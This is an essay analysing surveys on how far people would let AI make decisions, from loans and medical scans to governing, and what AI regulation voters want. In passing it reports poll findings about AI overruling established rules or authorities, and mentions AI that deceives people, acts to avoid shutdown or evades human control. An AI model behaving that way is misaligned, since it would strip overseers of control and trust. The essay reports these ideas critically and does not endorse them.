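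A group that trusts AI more than others do to provide information may trust it less to act. When YouGov asked Americans about shopping, 66% of baby boomers and 51% of Generation Z trusted AI to compare prices, but only 12% of boomers trusted it to place an order, compared with about 20% of Generation Z. Asking only about comparing prices would misleadingly suggest that older people were more willing to let AI shop for them.

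### Loans, jobs and parole

In the summer 2026 round of the National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers-led survey of American adults, fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide who is hired, gets a loan, enters college, is paroled or goes first for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, about half (45% to 54%) wanted no AI involved at all. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

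Many of the others would accept AI in a supporting role. Thirty-four percent would let it assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions.

In the same survey, general confidence in AI was a poor guide to whether people would let it make decisions. Forty-six percent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10% would give it the final say on any of the five decisions. So at least 36% had that confidence but would not give AI the final say on, for example, who gets a loan.

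The survey used an opt-in sample, which makes small percentages less reliable, but an earlier survey by the same project had a similar result. In that 2025 survey of New Jersey, 7% to 9% would have let AI make the final decision on the same five matters, according to Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*.

YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* found much more willingness. In June 2026, 25% of Americans said they definitely or probably would let AI decide, without human oversight, whether to approve them for a mortgage or loan. The results probably differ mainly because Rutgers' respondents could choose to let AI assist, while YouGov asked only how willing people were to let AI act unsupervised. Someone who mildly favors AI in banking would pick "assist" in the Rutgers survey and "probably would" in YouGov's. The Rutgers question is a better guide to what people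 want when they have a choice.

YouGov's respondents were most opposed to handing tasks to AI when a mistake could kill them. Sixty-five percent definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on without human oversight, and 57% said the same about driving their family on the highway. But 55% also ruled out letting AI decide whether to hire them, a decision that doesn't put lives at risk. The most acceptable tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering calls and messages, at 28% each.

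CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers a March survey of 2,500 adults. Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. CBS News describes the acceptable tasks as impersonal or boring and as having less direct impact on people. The harm a mistake could do to the person seems to matter more than boredom, since most people find taxes boring too but were less comfortable with AI doing them.

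People's comfort with AI also depends on whom it is judging. In April 2025, 23% of Americans were comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, 27% with it screening loan applications and 30% with it screening job applications, but 53% were comfortable with it helping the police identify suspects (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). Most people can imagine a bank refusing them a loan, but few expect to be a suspect. The wording may also have contributed, because AI would "assist" the police but "screen" the claims and applications, which could mean rejecting some before any human reads them.

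### Users and non-users

People who use AI every day are far more willing to delegate to it than people who never do, as YouGov's June poll shows.

| Would definitely or probably let AI… | Use AI at least daily | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| negotiate a major purchase without human oversight | 52% | 8% |
| choose the news they see each day without human oversight | 47% | 4% |
| assign their daily tasks and set their schedule (workers) | 69% | 14% |
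| evaluate their job performance (workers) | 59% | 8% |
| tutor their child in core subjects (parents) | 69% | 14% |

The poll had 1,126 respondents, so groups such as parents who use AI daily must have been small, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much.

As with optimism about AI, the link doesn't show that using AI makes people more willing to let it make decisions. Daily users also don't seem to know more about the technology. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got an average of 49% right, compared with 48% for all adults. They may still have a better practical sense of what AI can do, which such a test would miss.

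Even most daily users wouldn't give AI the final say on high-stakes decisions. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of adults used AI daily, and 10% would let AI alone decide on loans. If that 10% were all daily users, they would make up 37% of daily users, so at least 63% of daily users would not.

YouGov found that 31% of workers definitely would not let AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule. But in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of Americans said they were not willing to work directly under an AI supervisor that did those same things. YouGov's figure leaves out people who "probably" would not, but part of the gap may come from the word "supervisor", because people who would follow a schedule made by software may not want to call the software their boss.

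In everyday life, people sometimes delegate to AI without meaning to. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week, and that about as many had used AI for medical information. At around the same time, YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026) found that 54% thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if it doesn't include a diagnosis. The people who used AI for medical information could be different from those who would forbid it, so these results don't show that people act against their own views. The unchecked answers may also have been about minor matters, such as recipes.

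### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

People may want a human involved because they distrust AI's accuracy. Quinnipiac tried to remove that reason in its March 2026 poll by asking people to suppose it were proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. It then asked whose information they would prefer to rely on.

| Prefer to rely on | Share |
|---|---|
| A combination of AI and a human | 81% |
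| A human alone | 14% |
| AI alone | 3% |

No more than 5% of any group that Quinnipiac reported chose AI alone. People in households earning under $50,000 were more likely to want a human alone (20%) than people in households earning over $200,000 (8%).

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees the result as a sign of low trust in AI. It is also a sign of acceptance, since 84% wanted AI involved in reading their scans. Respondents chose whose information to rely on, so their answers don't show who they think should decide if the AI and the doctor disagree. Someone who chose the combination might want to follow the AI in every such case.

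People could have three reasons for wanting both an AI and a doctor. One is error-checking, since an AI that is better on average can still miss a tumor that a doctor would spot. If the AI missed 5 tumors in 100, the doctor missed 10, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1 tumor in 200.

That benefit is hard to get because the doctor has to know when to disagree with the AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the humans, adding a human tended to make the results worse. Quinnipiac's question describes that situation, so the second opinion most people want could make their diagnosis less accurate.

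A second possible reason is that patients want someone who can explain the diagnosis and be held accountable for a mistake, even if that person doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

The third is a preference for human judgment for its own sake. The 14% who wanted a human alone are the most likely to have this preference, because they chose the less accurate reader. But some of them may not have believed that anyone could prove the AI was better.

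Experiments suggest that patients resist medical AI partly because they worry it will overlook what is unusual about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were reluctant to rely on medical AI even when it performed as well as a doctor. The reluctance disappeared when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. A patient can therefore accept that an AI is better on average and still want a doctor to check that its advice fits their own case.

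For moral decisions, wanting a human to decide seems to matter more than wanting errors caught. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that people objected to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable, but people still preferred a human. Reading a scan is mostly a factual task, while deciding on parole involves judging what a person deserves. Error-checking may therefore explain most of the 81%, but it probably doesn't explain why so many Americans want no AI in parole decisions.

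Pollsters could separate the three reasons by asking people about different kinds of second reader. People who only want errors caught should accept a second, independent AI, and people who want someone to be accountable should accept a doctor who takes responsibility without looking at the scan. Those who reject both probably want human judgment for its own sake.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

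Before chatbots were common, psychologists studied similar choices about algorithms that made forecasts from data. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Each participant first saw how a statistical model performed, how a human performed, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

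Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human, even though its forecasts were better. This was true even of people who had watched it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, seems to show the opposite. Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved toward it:

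weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 158 has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. Participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

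The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst's experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform were also fairly willing to use it. The experiments also tested different degrees of delegation. Logg's participants could choose how much of the advice to take, while Dietvorst's had to tie their pay to one forecaster.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues let some participants slightly adjust a model's forecasts. This made them much more willing to use the model, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. A little control may therefore be enough to make delegation acceptable. That could help people benefit from accurate systems, but a bank could also win customers over by offering a right of appeal that rarely changes a decision.

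In polls, heavy users of AI are the most willing to delegate decisions to it. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite, since heavy users have seen the most mistakes. But they have also seen AI succeed many times, and people put off by its mistakes may have stopped using it.

### AI in public services

Governments already use AI to process claims and detect fraud. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked people in OECD countries how confident they were in six outcomes of government AI use. On average, 43% were confident that it would make services better suited to people's needs, 35% that it would treat people fairly, and 32% that it would protect their personal information. Thirty-five percent weren't confident in any of the six.

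Thirty-seven percent of respondents were confident that humans would keep oversight and the final say in critical areas, and 36% were not. This question measures what people expect of their governments. It doesn't show how many would let AI decide, because someone who strongly wants a human to have the final say could give either answer.

The OECD describes a Dutch scandal that shows why people might doubt such promises. A government system led to 26,000 families being wrongly accused of fraud and disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. Officials ran the system, but human control did not protect those families.

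Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that 40% of adults in Britain trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Forty-one percent said that AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. That statement combines two claims, and some who agreed may have been thinking of an AI judge and others of a chatbot that answers questions about garbage collection.

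### AI in political decisions

Many people object to AI even recommending how to vote. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results* (2026) found that in January 2026, 73% of Americans thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to do this, and 11% thought they should. In April the figures were 73% and 8%. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that about 37% were comfortable with using AI to help choose a candidate, but "help" could mean summarizing the candidates' positions without recommending one.

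People are also wary of AI in government. In December 2025, 63% of Americans and 66% of Britons told YouGov that they would never trust AI to make political decisions. The others did not necessarily approve, since they had only not selected this item from a list of things they would never trust AI to do.

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich compared how 572 people judged decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by politicians together with AI. Participants rated whether citizens had a say, whether the process was sound and whether the results would be good. They considered AI alone illegitimate on all three counts. Politicians alone did best on giving citizens a say, but the researchers found no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI on process or results.

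*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from three British studies. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI in an advisory role and thought it more suitable for less ideological decisions. Setting taxes, for example, is more ideological than timing traffic lights because it requires choosing between people who want different things.

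More recently, in the ninth round of its international Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project also found a strong preference for AI that helps people understand issues and make their own choices.

By contrast, two polls by Spain's IE University found many people willing to give AI a role in government. In 2019, a quarter of Europeans favored letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about a different proposal, which was to reduce the number of national members of parliament and give those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Fifty-one percent of Europeans were in favor. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were against.

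The questions and the countries differed, so the results don't show that support doubled in two years. The later question also combined giving an AI some seats in parliament with cutting the number of parliamentarians, and the cut is popular by itself. In a 2020 referendum, about 70% of Italian voters chose to cut the number of parliamentarians by more than a third. Human members could also still outvote an AI that held only some of the seats.

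In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 28% of participants in the Global Dialogues thought AI should overrule "established rules or authorities" when its calculations point to "a better outcome". This goes beyond letting AI decide alone, because the AI would be acting against people who are entitled to decide.

The wording makes the idea sound safer than it is. "A better outcome" implies that everyone agrees on what is better, but most political arguments are about that question. "Rules or authorities" could cover an ambulance system that ignores a speed limit as well as an AI that ignores a parliament. The review doesn't give the exact question or identify which round it came from, and it misreports another result. The 28% is therefore weak evidence of support for AI rule, though it suggests that some people would put results ahead of procedure.

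### Would people accept government by AI?

The results on trust might suggest the following argument:

1. People trust chatbots more than politicians.
2. People want whoever they trust more to make the decisions.
3. So people would accept government by AI.

The claim about trust has support from the Global Dialogues, though less from American polls.

People do not always want the party they trust more to make decisions for them. In round four of the Global Dialogues, at least 30% of participants trusted their chatbot but not elected officials. But in round nine, only 3.7% preferred to have AI make community decisions for them. The two rounds had different participants, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

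If "trust" means trusting AI to make decisions, the argument's second claim becomes more plausible, but the first loses its support, because fewer than four in ten participants agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. The argument works only if "trust" changes meaning, from believing that a chatbot is on one's side in the first claim to believing that it should have power in the second.

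Participants in Starke and Lünich's study objected to AI governing alone, but they objected much less to politicians deciding with its help. If those politicians approved nearly every recommendation, as Ruth's bank does, AI could in effect govern without voters having agreed to it.

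## What people want done, and what polls can justify

Most Americans want tighter control of AI, but that could mean anything from a safety test to a ban. Pollsters sometimes combine these demands. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that rates companies, published a chart of support for "pausing AI development", but according to its summary, the question was about "pausing or slowing" development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. Among Americans who use AI every day, 78% were in favor, but we can't tell from this how many wanted development to stop.

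### Regulate, slow down, pause or ban

| Preference | What happens to AI development | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | It continues under rules that companies must follow | A model must pass a government safety test before release |
| Slow down | It continues at a lower speed | Companies release a major model every two years |
| Pause until proven safe | It stops until someone meets a condition | Nobody builds a more powerful model until scientists agree that it would be safe |
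| Ban | It stops, with no plan to restart | Building superhuman AI is a crime |

These preferences can overlap in practice. A demanding safety test would slow companies down, and a pause until superhuman AI is proven safe would amount to a ban if nobody could ever prove it. But a person who wants safety tests may strongly oppose a pause, so support for one can't be counted as support for the other.

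### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute also asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and it reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
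| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Under the "no regulation" option in AIPI's questionnaire, the people who use AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under the safety standards, companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The "ban" would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's "for the time being", until more research had proved such systems safe. This is a pause, and voters who wanted a permanent ban could not choose one.

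The share of voters who want to ban more powerful AI appears to be 63% if you look only at the last row, but 21% if you look only at the second. The same people answered both questions, so at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over safety standards. Their answers are consistent if they like safety standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. The institute interprets the 63% similarly, as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition.

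The institute also says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three didn't. The description of the safety standards lists dangers they would prevent and mentions no drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower progress. Other questions in the survey did include the critics' case, for example that safety reviews would create red tape and slow innovation. On those questions, 59% supported government tests of national security risks, 65% supported a formal review before release and 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests. The proposals differ, so the lower figures don't measure the effect of the counterarguments, but majorities supported oversight even after reading an argument against it.

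### How the alternative creates a majority

In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 30 want no data center, 30 would accept any data center, and 40 would accept one only if its AI had to follow safety rules. If the ballot offers a ban or an unregulated data center, the ban wins 70 to 30. If it offers a ban or a regulated data center, the same voters, with the same views, reject the ban 70 to 30.

Something similar happened in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Offered a choice between no new data centers in their community and data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to keep them out and 21% chose to allow them. When the data centers came with rules for their AI, only 38% chose to keep them out and 47% chose to allow them. The wording of the ban was identical both times. (The rules included job protections such as retraining, so some voters may have been won over by those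 and not by the safety requirements.)

The alternative also affects people's answers when a poll question doesn't state it. ABC News reports that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the United States. People answering a question like that have to imagine what rules the data centers would follow, and many probably assume the current ones.

Even the institute makes a mistake when it describes its own results. It writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center that comes with AI rules, but those figures are from a third question, in which the only other option was a data center without such rules. When voters could refuse the data center altogether, Democrats split evenly, at 44% each, and Republicans accepted it by 54% to 29%.

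A campaigner against data centers could therefore commission the first question and a developer the third, and both could report their results accurately. The fairest question would offer all three options at once or ask people to rank them.

### What Americans want done about superhuman AI

Few pollsters ask what should happen to AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The main exception is the autumn 2025 Bryson Gillette survey of American adults, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

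Respondents read Bryson Gillette's description of each kind of AI. Expert-level AI would work toward complicated goals by itself and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work, such as running a research project or treating patients. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The descriptions also named companies working on each kind and said that proponents expected benefits while critics warned of risks. For superhuman AI, respondents also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That forecast is contested and may have made some respondents more cautious.

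Seventeen percent said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% said development should at least halt until the AI was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said never, and roughly another 34% wanted it only after such proof. Five percent wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible. A majority therefore wanted development to stop for now, but only a minority wanted a permanent stop, even for superhuman AI.

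Respondents were also asked separately whether they supported various approaches to advanced AI. Seventy-three percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. Respondents could support more than one approach, so at least 37% supported both. A person could want a pause first and slow development afterward, but some were probably approving of anything that sounded careful. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% of them also supported *unrestricted* development. These answers indicate people's general preferences but are a poor guide to which law they would choose.

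### Polls without a campaigning sponsor

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for limits on AI, so it helps to compare their poll results with those of news organizations and universities.

CBS News and YouGov found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete, and they hoped it would bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. People tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

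A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended two days later included a direct question about a slowdown. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The other 32% were unsure or gave no answer. Slowing down had a clear lead, but only a narrow majority of all adults supported it, and the poll was taken in a month when AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown.

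The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. By the summer, Annenberg found that 68% said it had done too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The question didn't specify what further regulation would involve, so one respondent might want labels on faked videos and another a halt to the whole industry.

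| Preference | Campaigning sponsor | No campaigning sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 68% say government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) |
| Slow down | 73% support slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute) | 55% call slowing down good (The Straits Times) |
| Pause until proven safe | 64% support (Future of Life Institute); 21% over safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | – |
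| Ban or stop | 30% for superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute) | "Very few" (CBS News) |

The sponsored figures are higher, but the questions differ too much to attribute this to sponsorship. All these pollsters found that Americans want more regulation and that most don't want a permanent end to AI. CBS asked about AI as a whole, which includes chatbots and spam filters, so its result is consistent with the finding that 30% would never allow superhuman AI.

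The evidence for public support of a pause is the weakest. It comes mostly from polls sponsored by campaign groups, and support falls from a majority to about a fifth when respondents can choose safety standards instead.

### What people would give up to be safe from AI

The usual argument against strict rules is that China would overtake the United States. Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers one such poll. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports another, which Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological competitiveness.

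| The choice | Source and date | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or the fastest development even with fewer rules | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 80% | 9% |
| Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | The Straits Times, September 2026 | 73% | 23% |
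| More safety review, or helping American companies develop AI quickly | AIPI, June 2026 | 69% | 19% |

The Gallup result is the hardest to attribute to its sponsor's influence, because the sponsor, a group that wants America to win the technology race, had no obvious interest in finding that people would accept slower progress.

These choices were fairly easy to make, though. Few people want to oppose "safe and responsible" development, and Reuters/Ipsos didn't state in its question that safety would mean losing the country's lead. At least 18% of those respondents chose safety over staying ahead but did not call a slowdown a good thing. They may have thought that the country could have safe AI without slowing down.

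In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules might hand the lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. The question presented the loss of the lead only as a possibility and didn't explain what a Chinese lead would mean for the voter.

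People also want America to stay ahead. In an earlier Change Research survey, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. When the AI Policy Institute asked about goals, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate. Voters seem to want both safety and the lead, and to choose safety when a pollster makes them pick one, though some may not believe they have to choose.

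In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 70% for economic growth and 60% for competing with other countries. Yet 57% wanted to halt expert-level AI until it was proven safe, or never to develop it, so at least 40% held both views. Respondents weren't told how many patients might die waiting. Asking whether they would still want a halt if it delayed a cancer drug by five years would test how firm their preference is.

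Worry about jobs mostly leads people to favor regulation. In August 2025, Ipsos found that 61% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure economic stability, compared with 68% for public safety. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. CBS found that more workers expected AI to make their own job easier than harder, but they may still want regulation if they also expect fewer jobs overall.

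### Who should make the rules

Fox reported that voters were divided over who should oversee AI. Twenty-eight percent chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. But state governments, Congress and the president are all parts of government, and together they got 61%. The AI Policy Institute found almost the same split when it asked voters to choose between standards led by government (62%) and by companies (24%). Voters disagree much more about which part of government should oversee AI than about whether government should.

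Most respondents in the institute's survey would let states regulate AI. Half would allow it until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules even if Congress passes one. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

People can want government rules without trusting the government to write good ones. In another Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey put international scientific organizations first, just ahead of national regulators, among those who should decide about the development of both expert-level and superhuman AI. Confidence in American regulation is also limited abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the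 United States and 27% for China.

### The argument from polls to policy

Campaigners often treat results like these as instructions to politicians. In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, and argued that policymakers needed to know what their constituents wanted. The Future of Life Institute called its 2025 results "a clear mandate" for caution. The full argument goes roughly like this:

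1. Most people fear losing control of AI.
2. Their answers to pollsters are considered views.
3. Those views favor binding limits on AI.
4. Governments should give such views weight.
5. So governments have a reason to set binding limits.

People care more about other worries, which weakens the first premise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that, when asked which worries them more, voters lean toward economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. Pollsters also get large majorities partly by counting people who are only "somewhat" concerned.

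A supporter of limits can reply that a person may fear two things at once. The supporter can also argue for limits without appealing to fear, because many people who aren't afraid want more regulation too. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive said the government had done too little, though this group was only about 7% of the sample. Among people who expected equal good and harm, the figure was 57%.

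Which limits on AI would meet the public's demand for regulation depends on why people want it. If they mainly want to protect jobs, that doesn't justify a law about off switches, even though 86% of voters favor one when asked.

### Are these considered views?

Many people know little about the policies they are judging. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), from an Australian charitable foundation, says that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. Most thought these could be effective, but they formed that opinion during the survey, after reading some basic information. The Stanford report says that over a third of people in the United States were unsure whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough.

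Voters also rarely prioritize AI. In The Argument's 2026 poll, 6% named it as one of their two most important issues, though a Fox News poll found that voters see AI regulation as urgent. People seem willing to call an issue urgent when a pollster raises it, but then vote based on other concerns, such as food prices.

The best evidence that the views are real is that people gave similar answers when asked again. Annenberg asked the same people about AI's impact on the country twice, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 between their answers, where 1 would mean that the two sets lined up perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. These opinions were about as steady as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. Annenberg gives no such figure for the question about regulation, and it didn't ask about losing control.

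The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions also give a little evidence that voters weren't picking at random. Voters preferred safety standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, and the widest margin was for safety standards over no regulation.

Supporters of limits also say that people who know more about AI want stricter rules. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of people with high scores on a test about AI called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to be more worried, so higher scores would be linked to worry even if general knowledge made no difference. People who described themselves as experts were more open than most to unrestricted development.

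Voters don't need technical knowledge to have a considered view about who should bear a risk. Most patients can't say how a drug works, but they can reasonably want it tested before they take it. This argument supports the general demand for testing, but not specific rules such as how much computing power should trigger a review, because most people have no view on those details.

### Do people's views favor binding limits?

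Campaigners wrote many of the questions behind the third premise, which is an obvious reason to doubt it. But the claim that people want binding rules is also supported by Annenberg, Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos polls. Voters also doubt the main alternative, letting companies restrain themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of adults thought regulations proposed by the AI industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and a third weren't sure.

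The objection is much stronger against anyone who uses these polls to support a ban. "Binding limits" can mean a required safety test, which most voters want, or an end to superhuman AI, which 30% of adults want. Evidence of support for required testing therefore does not establish the same support for a ban.

### The case against limits

Opponents of strict limits can accept all the poll results above and still reject the fourth premise, or at least deny that public opinion should carry much weight on this subject. They think slowing AI down would do harm that survey respondents don't see. The AI Policy Institute, which disagrees with them, gives a fairly full summary of their case: AI is already speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small businesses do what only large firms could before. Rules that come too early would sacrifice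 those gains and let China gain ground.

For many of them, China is the deciding issue. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make America lose its lead. Brad Smith of Microsoft has said that the country must not slow down, because China might race ahead. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told citizens of democracies that "it is better for you to cheer on the success of OpenAI" than that of authoritarian governments. On this view, an American pause wouldn't make the world safer, because a government that Americans can't vote out would build the same powerful systems a little later.

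Opponents also distrust the regulators. They warn of red tape and of officials deciding which products reach the public, and many voters also doubt the government's competence. Trump prefers to leave more to the companies. He said their leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves after a White House meeting in September 2026.

Supporters of limits can partly answer concerns about China by proposing that countries agree on shared safety standards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported this and 26% opposed it after reading the objection that China might carry on without restrictions. This was among the weakest results for any safety measure in the survey, so the objection may have persuaded some people.

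Voters can legitimately decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, since they would bear the risk. Their views therefore deserve some weight even when experts disagree, though a government is still free to reject a popular policy if it has good evidence that the policy would backfire. Polls can't settle factual questions, such as whether China would pull ahead or how many drugs a pause would delay, because a majority can be wrong about them.

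AI is a low priority for most voters, so a politician who ignores the demand for regulation may lose few votes, particularly as the Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. Elections are therefore a poor guide to what voters want on AI, which makes polls more useful as evidence. A legislature could fairly cite polls to justify requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, but one that wanted to ban superhuman AI permanently would still have to win over most of the public.
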